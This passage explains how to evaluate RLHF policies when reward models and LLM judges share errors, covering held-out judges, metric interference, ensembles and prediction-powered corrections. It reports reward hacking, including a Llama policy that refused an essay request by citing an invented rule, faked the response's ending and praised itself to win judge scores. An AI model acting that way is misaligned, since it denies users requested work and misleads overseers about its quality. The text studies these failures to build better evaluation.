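The bell-curve model from earlier shows how much this matters. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the standard deviations of the errors of the training reward model and of the judge, let $\rho$ be the correlation between those errors, and assume that neither depends on the true reward. Then

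$$\text{inflation of the judge's score} \;=\; \rho\,\frac{s_2}{s_1}\times \text{inflation of the training score}$$

In the last section's example, training raised policy A's score by 2.0 points but its true reward by only 1.6, while policy B gained 1.7 on both. Suppose the judge's errors are as large as the training model's and have a correlation of 0.5 with them. A then gains 1.8 points under the judge and B gains 1.7, so the judge still ranks the worse policy first. It would rank them correctly only if the correlation were below 0.25. The gap between A's two scores is 0.2 points, which understates the real inflation of 0.4.

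### Splitting the preference data

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then trained policies against reward models from one half and scored the policies throughout training with reward models from the other. The policies and the scoring models each came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

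The two scores agreed closely at first but diverged after about 150,000 training samples, with the training reward model giving the higher score. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually scored badly with the 52-billion-parameter judge. Larger judges also gave more widely separated scores to small and large policies. Bai and colleagues took this as further evidence of robustness, but a more confident reward model would spread its scores more widely even if it were no more robust.

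Bai and colleagues compare their design to the ordinary division of data into training and test sets, but they warn that it is not conclusive because both reward models may fail in the same way. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overfitting, where a model does worse on new examples of the same task, from overoptimization, where a policy gets better at earning a score that is not quite the right goal. A reward model trained on the second half of the data can expose errors that come from the particular comparisons in the first half. But if annotators favor confident answers in both halves, both reward models will learn to favor them too.

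A stricter test is to have people compare policies from different stages of training, which Bai and colleagues did for a later model. The reward model predicted much larger gains than crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of the discrepancy came from the prompts. During training, the reward model scored single replies to conversations written by other models, whereas each crowdworker held a whole conversation with the policies being compared. Some of what looks like overoptimization can therefore be a mismatch between two prompt sets.

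Eisenstein and colleagues think the split-data test also understates the problem because both reward models were built from base models with the same pretraining. To measure the effect, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. On ordinary test pairs, the 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate. Eisenstein and colleagues then used each to pick the best of 64 summaries and had the others score its choice.

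At 3 billion parameters, the reward model that picked the summaries measured a gain of 2.21 points over a single random summary. Reward models with the same pretraining measured a gain of 1.96, and those with different pretraining measured 1.68. Judging with a model that shared the pretraining therefore exposed only about half of the inflation found with different pretraining. The gap was no smaller than in the smallest models. Even 1.68 may be too high, since all 25 reward models were trained on the same human comparisons. When Eisenstein and colleagues judged the reinforcement learning runs with a prompted PaLM 2 model that had never been exposed to those comparisons, they found more overoptimization than with a large T5 judge trained on the comparisons.

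### Metric interference in translation

Translation researchers have a longer history of choosing outputs with one metric and evaluating them with another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call it *metric interference* when the same metric, or a related one, influences both a system's outputs and its evaluation. They point out that switching to another metric works only if the two have nothing in common beyond their agreement with human judgment. This is unlikely, because most trained translation metrics have similar architectures and training data.

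Their main experiment used Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model that normally builds each translation from the most probable next words. For comparison, they had it generate 20 candidates and selected one by minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate most similar to the rest according to a metric. The table shows results for English to Chinese. COMET, BLEURT, CometKiwi and MetricX are trained networks, while chrF and BLEU measure overlap with a human reference.

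| Translation chosen by | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |

Choosing translations by their COMET scores raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. CometKiwi and MetricX scores also improved, so a researcher who used either as the independent check would have concluded that the translations had got better, while one who used chrF would have concluded the opposite. BLEURT also fell in this translation direction, but in the other three tested, choosing by COMET improved BLEURT scores and choosing by BLEURT improved COMET scores.

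The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because a good translation can use different words from the reference. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that word-overlap metrics may be biased against translations chosen by a trained metric. To separate this bias from a real drop in quality, they looked at individual sentences. When they compared two Tower models of different sizes, neither of which used a metric to choose translations, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of sentences. When COMET chose the translations, agreement fell to about 63%, and on roughly a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Sentences with no change in chrF gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Ordinarily, when two systems differ by that much, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time.

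Choosing translations by BLEURT distorted COMET's scores in a similar but weaker way. The same distortion appeared in the relationship between COMET scores and human ratings, which is the most important evidence that the extra points did not all reflect better quality. In the 2024 round of WMT, an annual translation competition, a Tower system that chose its outputs with COMET ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings.

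LLM judges were no more reliable when they also selected the outputs. When the judge model Prometheus 2 chose the Chinese-to-English translations, its own average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Interference was weaker when a metric was used only to select the training data. Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 80,000 translations selected with one metric from a pool of 10 million. Each metric tended to favor the model trained on data selected with that metric, but nearly all of them, including chrF and BLEU, scored these models above one trained on a random selection. The scores were therefore evidence that filtering helped, but they couldn't establish which filter was best.

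### Predicting the score without interference

MINTADJUST, the correction that Pombal and colleagues propose, replaces the suspect metric's score with a prediction from other metrics. For a system that used COMET, it has four steps:

1. Collect translations from at least one system that used no metric, and score each translation with COMET and with several other metrics.
2. Fit a regression that predicts a translation's COMET score from its other scores. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages many small decision trees.
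3. Score the translations from the systems under comparison with the other metrics.
4. Put those scores into the regression, and average its predictions for each system in place of the real COMET scores.

The regression learns how COMET normally relates to the other metrics, so a translation gets no credit for COMET points that the other metrics don't support. It needs no human ratings. However, the other metrics may be inflated too, and the regression doesn't remove inflation that they all share with COMET. Pombal and colleagues hope that a large and varied set of metrics will dilute it.

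The method was tested on the human ratings from WMT24, using every comparison between the Tower system and a competitor. The measure, soft pairwise accuracy, is 1 minus the difference between two p-values for the same ranking, one from the human ratings and one from the metric. To score well, a metric therefore has to rank the two systems in the same order as the human ratings do, with about the same statistical confidence.

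| | All competitors | Strongest competitors |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction did as well as or better than every individual metric. Across all competitors, it did no better than uncorrected COMET, and against the strongest ones (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) it did only slightly better. Switching to MetricX or to xCOMET, another trained metric, would have been slightly worse than keeping uncorrected COMET.

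Pombal and colleagues also tried 18 versions of MINTADJUST with different metrics and training systems. The best version used only metrics that compare a translation with a human reference, and it scored 0.866. Picking the best of 18 on the test data exaggerates its advantage, though all three versions that used only such metrics scored above 0.85. Open-ended chat rarely comes with reference answers, so this version has no direct equivalent for reward models. Pombal and colleagues tested only translation and leave policies trained on preferences to future work.

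### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to do this. The simplest takes the mean, and worst-case scoring takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted scoring subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

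where $\bar r$ is the mean of the members' scores $r_i$. If five reward models give an answer 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 4.2, the last has probably made a mistake. The mean is 2.4, the worst case is 1.8, and the uncertainty-weighted score with $\lambda = 0.5$ is 1.99. But if all five make the same mistake and give 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4, the three methods return 4.2, 4.0 and 4.19, and none of them corrects it.

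Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the data, and in some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five small reward models that differed only in random seed. With best-of-$n$ and noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring showed no overoptimization even at $n = 12{,}500$, but mean scoring led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. With PPO, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring still needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

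Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preference data. Ensembles helped, especially when their members had different pretraining. For best-of-64 summaries from the 3-billion-parameter models, the large T5 judge rated the chosen summary above the starting policy's summary 90.0% of the time when the ensemble members had different pretraining, 87.3% when they shared it, and 85.3% with a single reward model. But in reinforcement learning, some policies still learned tricks that every member rewarded. About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for overall quality, while training for factual consistency made them short and led them to leave out numbers, which made them harder to contradict.

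Disagreement among the members did not reveal these tricks. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about close calls but can agree on wrong judgments of responses far from their training data. Training moves a policy towards such responses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean score converges to the one that is best for the average reward model. If that average is biased, adding members only brings the policy closer to the biased target.

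The same limit applies to a panel of judges that evaluates finished policies. If every pair of $k$ judges has errors with correlation $\rho$, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With $\rho = 0.5$, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Across 1,000 items the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The judges'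 majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

Two other sets of inference questions gave similar figures, as did RewardBench, where the judges compared pairs of responses and were worth 2.0 votes. Giving more weight to accurate judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Some shared errors may reflect questions on which people also disagree, but on the first dataset Kohli could attribute only 7% to 14% of the loss to difficulty. Replacing the panel with its best single judge requires human labels to identify that judge.

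### Choosing the second judge

A useful second judge has to be accurate as well as independent. Of the metrics Pombal and colleagues tested at WMT24, chrF had the least in common with COMET, but it ranked the systems far less accurately than any other metric. Among accurate judges, a developer can look for one that differs from the first in its preference data, base model and scoring method.

The evidence is mixed on whether the data or the base model matters more. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) measured how often models favored one opening phrase over another when the response stayed the same. The base models had different patterns before preference training but similar ones after training on the same preference data, so reward models built on different base models can acquire the same bias from a shared dataset.

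By contrast, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on different base models can differ even when trained on the same data. They scored every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to favor words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favored words about individual achievement and freedom. Christian and colleagues then trained reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Training on roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap, but reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two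 after that many. One-word answers are a narrow test, and the scores of full responses may differ less.

Two reward models can therefore still share errors if they differ only in their data or only in their base model. Two models downloaded from a public leaderboard may well have both in common, because many developers start from the same few base models and preference datasets. Using a different type of judge reduces the overlap further. If the policy was trained against a Bradley–Terry reward model, the developer could use a prompted judge from another company, or unit tests for programming tasks. The second judge must also not be used during development, because it is no longer held out once its scores have been used to choose among checkpoints.

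### Disagreement and agreement between judges

If two judges rank policies A and B differently on the same responses, and both leads are larger than sampling error, at least one judge is wrong about which policy is better, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which judge. The disagreement is more informative when A was trained against the judge that ranks it higher, since inflation of that judge's scores for A would produce this pattern. Reading the responses on which the judges differ most can help find the cause. Reporting only the more favorable judge's result hides the disagreement from readers.

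Agreement between judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Gehrmann had language models judge whether news summaries were supported by the original articles. The reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Yet no language model in the test matched the human labels on more than 74% of summaries. If two judges are each right 72% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 60%. To agree on 89%, they must both be wrong on about 22%. Some of those shared errors are probably mistakes in the human labels, but high agreement still doesn't mean high accuracy. In Kohli's first dataset, unanimous verdicts from all nine judges were wrong 9.1% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

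### Gold reward models and people

Experiments with a gold reward model, such as those by Gao and colleagues on overoptimization, treat one held-out judge as the truth, errors included.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how misleading this can be. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They used its scores to train smaller judges built on Qwen3, then trained policies against those judges. As expected, when the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, the policies reached nearly the maximum score from their own judge while their gold scores fell. When the smaller judges reasoned first, the gold scores kept rising, and rose quickly after 700 to 1,000 training steps, so by the experiment's standard the reasoning judges had solved the problem.

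Liu and colleagues then read the outputs. When asked for a 350-word essay on which habits to change in order to succeed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy refused. It cited an invented rule against writing text, added a line that made the response appear to have ended, and followed it with a note praising the refusal. The policy used this strategy consistently in the roughly 100 outputs they inspected. The gold judge kept giving high scores even after they added instructions aimed at the strategy.

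Using GPT-4.1 as a second judge didn't reveal the problem either. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5. The benchmark used different prompts and compared responses in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share more weaknesses than two judges from different companies would. Policies trained from two other base models did not do as well on the benchmark.

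The successful judges had learned by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained judges by reinforcement learning alone. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained this way agreed with the gold judge almost as well as one trained by imitation (85.1 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect), but policies trained against it lost gold reward, as usually happens. One plausible explanation is that the imitating judges picked up the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit them could exploit the gold judge too.

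Simulated preferences are also simpler than human ones. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which can't reproduce the biases that real annotators share. A gold reward model's preferences also can never form a cycle. This may partly explain why ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization for best-of-$n$ in Coste and colleagues' simulation, while policies still exploited ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments with human data.

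A falling gold score is good evidence that a policy is exploiting its training reward model, because two reward models with the same errors would not disagree. If the gold score rises, the policy may have improved, or it may have found an error that both reward models share. People have biases too, but a person who asked for an essay would have noticed that the Llama policy didn't write one.

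## Correcting the score with a small set of human labels

Two automatic judges can share an error, so a developer who wants to know how much a reward model misjudges two policies eventually has to ask people. Having people judge every answer would make the reward model unnecessary, so the developer has them judge only the answers to a small random sample of prompts, estimates the reward model's error from that sample, and corrects the scores on the remaining prompts. Researchers call these trusted, expensive human judgments *oracle labels*.

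Scores alone can't replace human labels, even if the judge's error rates are the same for every policy. Suppose a judge grades answers 1, 2 or 3. Policy X gets 40% ones, 30% twos and 30% threes, while policy Y gets 5% ones and 95% twos. If the judge is always right, Y is better, with an average of 1.95 against 1.90. But suppose instead that the judge gives a 2 to half of all answers that deserve a 3. Then 60% of X's answers deserve a 3, and X is better, with a true average of 2.20 against 1.95. Both explanations fit the grades, so more grades from the same judge wouldn't show which policy is better. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that this ambiguity can arise on any scale with three or more levels. With only two levels, the ranking is correct as long as the judge beats random guessing and its error rates are the same for every policy.

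### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a few labels with many cheap predictions. Suppose policies A and B have both answered every prompt. On prompt $i$, let $d_i$ be the reward model's score for A's answer minus its score for B's, and let $h_i$ be the same difference in human ratings. People rate the answers to $n$ prompts chosen at random, which leaves $N$ prompts with scores only. The estimate of the human gap is

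$$\hat\Delta_\lambda = \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabeled}} d_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labeled}} \big(h_i - \lambda d_i\big)$$

The first term multiplies the average reward gap by a weight $\lambda$. The second adds the average error that remains on the labeled prompts. Since both sets of prompts come from the same distribution, the expected value is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[d] + \mathbb{E}[h] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[d] = \mathbb{E}[h]$$

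The reward gap cancels, so the estimate is unbiased no matter what faults the reward model has, including differential bias. This requires only that the labeled prompts are a random sample and that $\lambda$ doesn't depend on their labels.

Rearranging the formula makes the reward model's role clearer:

$$\hat\Delta_\lambda = \bar h_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar d_{\text{unlabeled}} - \bar d_{\text{labeled}}\big)$$

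The estimate starts from the human result and adjusts it for chance differences between the labeled prompts and the others. If the reward model gives A the same lead on both sets, the estimate stays at the human result, however large that lead is. If A's lead is smaller on the labeled prompts, those prompts were probably unfavorable to A, so the estimate moves up.

The weight affects only the precision. Let $\sigma_h^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$ be the variances of the two gaps across prompts and $\rho$ their correlation. The variance of the estimate is

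$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta_\lambda) = \frac{\lambda^2\sigma_d^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_h^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_d^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_h\sigma_d}{n}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best weight and the variance it achieves:

$$\lambda^* = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_d}\cdot\frac{N}{N+n}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right)$$

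The weight also converts reward-model points into the units of the human labels. If people chose the better answer instead of giving scores, $h_i$ can be 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the estimate becomes a win rate.

The original version of PPI fixed $\lambda$ at 1. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) made the weight adjustable and showed how to estimate it from the data, a step called power tuning. If the predictions are useless, the weight goes to zero and the estimate uses only the labels. Estimating $\lambda$ from the same labels can introduce a slight bias, which becomes negligible as the number of labels grows. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) adapted the method to evaluating AI models, including systems such as Chatbot Arena.

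Suppose people label 200 prompts and another 2,000 have only reward-model scores. Suppose also that both gaps have variance 1 and that their correlation is 0.6. The labels alone give a standard error of $\sqrt{1/200}$, or 0.071. The best weight is $0.6 \times 2000/2200$, about 0.55, and it lowers the standard error to 0.058. Without the scores, that precision would take about 300 labels, roughly 100 more.

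If A's reward-model score leads by 0.13 on the unlabeled prompts and 0.10 on the labeled ones, while people put A behind by 0.05, the estimate is $-0.05 + 0.55 \times (0.13 - 0.10)$, or about −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.08. The developer would have shipped A based on the scores alone, but the labels provide no evidence that people prefer it.

### When the scores save few labels

The savings depend on the correlation. For the same 200 labeled and 2,000 unlabeled prompts:

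| Correlation of the two gaps | Standard error, best weight | Labels needed for the same precision without scores | Standard error, weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 200 | 0.102 |
| 0.3 | 0.068 | 218 | 0.087 |
| 0.6 | 0.058 | 297 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 0.036 | 759 | 0.039 |

If the reward model's predictions have a weight of 1 and correlate only weakly with the human labels, the estimate is worse than one from the labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states that this happens when the variance of the predictions exceeds twice their covariance with the labels. When predictions and labels have equal variance, this means a correlation below roughly 0.5.

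With unlimited unlabeled prompts, the share of labels saved is $\rho^2$, as *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) shows for a version of the method that can use either an LLM judge or a reward model. A correlation of 0.6 therefore saves at most 36% of the labels, and the 2,000 prompts in the example are enough for most of that saving.

Real correlations can be lower. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences in a set of Arena comparisons. If the human votes and GPT-5.2's verdicts each split evenly between the two answers, that agreement rate corresponds to a correlation of 0.37, which would reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 13%.

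The relevant correlation is between the gap in reward scores and the gap in human labels for the two models' answers to the same prompt. It can be lower than the correlation for individual answers, because differences between prompts cancel when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. It may be especially low for two checkpoints from the same training run, since their answers often differ very little in quality. A developer can measure it on the first 50 or 100 labels before deciding how many more to buy.

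The method reduces the number of human labels needed, but rarely to a small number. Detecting a true gap of 0.1 with 80% probability takes about 780 labels without reward model scores. It still takes about 500 if the scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the labels and unlabeled prompts are unlimited.

The best division of a budget depends on prices. If a label costs $c$ times as much as generating and scoring the answers to one prompt, the variance formula gives the best share of prompts to label:

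$$\frac{n}{N+n} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho^2\,c}}$$

If the reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with human labels, the most precise estimate for a fixed budget comes from labeling a third of the prompts when a human label costs 16 times as much as a reward model score, and about 4% when it costs 1,000 times as much.

### Results on human votes

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested several corrections on real Arena votes. They used votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same answers. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers kept a random 10% of the votes as labels and hid the rest.

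For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, 90% confidence intervals based only on the judge's verdicts never contained the true win rate. With GPT-5.2 as the judge on one pair, they nearly always did, because its errors happened to cancel out. PPI++ intervals contained the true win rate about 90% of the time for every combination.

However, the PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average, while the usual formula applied to the 41 to 49 votes alone gives widths of 0.23 to 0.26. The correction therefore removed the judges' bias, but the judges' verdicts apparently added no precision to the votes. The true win rates were between 45% and 52%, so none of these intervals could reliably have shown which model was better.

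Chen and colleagues also tested the Rogan–Gladen estimator, an older correction from medical testing. It uses the human labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity (the share of real wins it identifies correctly) and specificity (the same share for real losses), then uses them to estimate the true win rate from the judge's verdicts. The calculation divides by Youden's $J$, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. $J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for random guessing. Here it ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, and dividing by such small numbers magnifies errors in the estimates. The resulting intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1.

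When labels are very scarce, a small bias may be acceptable if it reduces noise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate together with the judge's error rates, and restricts those error rates to ranges that the labels make plausible. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Estimating separately for answers on which the judge was more and less confident lowered it by up to about 30%. But if the ranges exclude the real error rates, the estimate is biased, which could change which policy looks better in a close comparison.

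### Choosing which prompts to label

PPI assumes that people label a random sample, but a developer may prefer to have them label mostly the hardest cases. Suppose the reward model rates half the prompts as close calls and half as clear wins, and people label 30% of the close calls but only 10% of the clear wins. If the average leftover error is 0 on close calls and 0.4 on clear wins, the true average is 0.2. The labeled sample contains three close calls for every clear win, so its plain average is only 0.1. Weighting each label by one over its chance of selection corrects this underestimate.

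Public leaderboards face a harder version of the problem because they choose comparisons partly from earlier votes, to make better use of scarce votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard, the first-placed model could plausibly have had any rank from 1 to 29. The paper's method, PP-Rank, combines selection weights with judge predictions and gives each pair of models its own $\lambda$ if needed.

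Sargent and colleagues simulated a leaderboard of ten models with 10,000 votes and 30,000 more prompts assessed only by a panel of LLM judges. After a short initial phase, 90% of comparisons were between the five models leading at the time. They computed 90% intervals for the gap in score between every pair of models. With ordinary PPI++, the interval for at least one pair never contained the true gap. With PP-Rank, the worst pair's interval contained it 88% of the time, and the mean squared error of the models' scores was 36% lower than with votes alone. A Skywork reward model simulated the voters, so the experiment tests the statistical method but not how well LLM judges predict people's votes.

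Sargent and colleagues also prove that human votes are still needed, however accurate the judge is. If people's choices are partly unpredictable and the chance of comparing a given pair falls to zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can keep improving at the usual rate.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

PPI++ multiplies every score by the same weight, which wastes information if the relationship between scores and human ratings is curved. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a flexible curve gave narrower intervals in such cases, while every corrected method kept its intervals valid. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use a curve of this kind and try to reuse it for new policies. Their procedure has four steps:

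1. Collect oracle labels for a small random sample of one base policy's answers.
2. Fit a curve that converts a judge's score into the expected oracle label.
3. Apply the curve to every policy's scores and average the results.
4. Collect about 50 to 200 labels for each new policy and test whether the average leftover error is zero. If it isn't, fit a new curve for that policy or report no level for it.

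In its simplest form, the curve in step 2 is monotone, so a higher score never gets a lower value. Suppose equal numbers of answers have scores of 6, 7 and 8, and their average labels are 0.50, 0.64 and 0.60. The averages for 7 and 8 are in the wrong order, so the method pools them and assigns both scores the combined average, 0.62. Pooling keeps the overall average equal to that of the labels. Landesberg and Narayan recommend a second version that also accounts for answer length, since many judges overrate long answers.

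The experiment tested the procedure on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five policies. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided the oracle labels. The experiment varied the number of prompts from 500 to about 5,000 and the labeled share from 5% to 100%, with 50 repetitions of each combination. The table shows the share of policy pairs that each method ranked correctly, averaged over all settings.

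| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Judge scores, uncorrected | 90.9% |
| Monotone curve | 91.8% |
| Curve that also uses length | 94.4% |
| Self-normalized reweighting of the base policy's logged answers | 38.3% |
| The same, with stabilized weights and a monotone curve | 47.1% |
| New answers and reweighted logs combined, with length | 94.1% |

Most of the improvement over uncorrected scores came from correcting for length. The 94% average is partly due to easy comparisons, since four of the ten pairs include the deliberately unhelpful policy.

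Reweighting logged answers ranked the policies less accurately than guessing. Stabilizing the weights kept a few answers from dominating the estimate, but the ranking was still close to chance. Landesberg and Narayan trace this to two problems. For the three policies that really differed from the base, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers resembled what the new policy would typically write. The probabilities used to compute the weights were also unreliable. For the copy with a different seed, the weights should all have been equal, but they varied so much that the effective sample size was only 26% of the log's size.

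The correction affected confidence intervals much more than rankings. The 95% intervals from uncorrected scores never contained a policy's true average, although the same scores were 90.9% accurate on rankings, where shared errors cancel. Calibration reduced the typical error in a policy's average from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, but intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact still contained the true average only 15% to 52% of the time. Coverage reached about 95% when Landesberg and Narayan refitted the curve on resampled data and added the average leftover error on the labeled answers, as in PPI. These error and coverage figures exclude the unhelpful policy.

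The unhelpful policy failed the audit in step 4. The curve from the base policy overrated it by an average of 0.31, so Landesberg and Narayan would not report a level for it, although it still ranked last. The other three policies passed. In a separate programming test, GPT-4o-mini failed the audit when it judged its own code, which it overrated by 0.065.

Passing the audit does not rule out an average error large enough to affect a comparison between policies. If the leftover error has a standard deviation of 0.2, a test with 50 labels will reliably detect an average error of 0.08, and one with 200 labels an error of 0.04. Two good policies can easily differ by less than that. Errors can also cancel within the average, for example if the curve overrates a policy's long answers and underrates its short ones. For comparing two policies, it is better to add the measured leftover error to each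 estimate, as PPI does, than to test whether it is zero and then ignore it. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on this adjustment after a failed audit because it fixes only the average, but a comparison of expected rewards needs only the average.

In the most favorable setting, with about 5,000 prompts and 5% of the base policy's answers labeled, the method ranked 99% of pairs correctly. It cost $4.05 for all five policies, excluding the audit, compared with $55 for labeling everything. At the same prices, auditing the other four policies would add $0.44 with 50 labels each, or $1.76 with 200 each. Human labels cost far more than calls to GPT-5, so the audit could easily become the largest expense if humans did the labeling.

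The experiment tested how well one LLM judge predicts the judgments of another LLM, the oracle, so it doesn't show how well a scalar reward model predicts human judgments. Both LLMs came from OpenAI and may share preferences that human raters don't have. With human labels, the remaining errors would probably be larger and noisier, and more policies might fail the audit.

### Labels from every compared policy

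Reusing one policy's labels to correct another's score means each new comparison needs almost no new labeling, but those labels can't reveal the differential bias. In the houseplant example, the reward model overrated A by 0.5 and underrated B by 0.1. If the gardener had graded only A's answers, the developer would have subtracted 0.5 from both averages, and A would still have led by 0.4.

Using the same curve for two policies can distort the comparison even if the reward model's errors are random and average zero for both. In the bell-curve example, a curve fitted to the base policy's answers multiplies score differences by 0.8, because high-scoring answers are partly overrated. If a new policy is truly 1 point better on average and its scores aren't inflated, the curve gives an improvement of only 0.8 points. That discount may be exactly right for a policy trained against the reward model,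 so applying the same curve to both policies favors the one with the inflated score.

Landesberg and Narayan observed a related effect with 9,999 Arena preference pairs. The first answer won about 51% of the test pairs. When they fitted the curve to labels with 30% wins, it underestimated the win rate by 0.14, and when they fitted it to labels with 70% wins, it overestimated the rate by the same amount.

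*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction can make a wrong ranking worse. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, which have known answers. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, acted as judges.

| Gemma's lead in percentage points | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 4.8 | 0.3 |
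| Judges' raw verdicts | −12.7 and −11.5 | −4.6 and −3.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 and −21.8 | −8.9 and −5.7 |
| PPI++, labels from each model | 14.9 and 13.7 | −0.9 and −0.8 |

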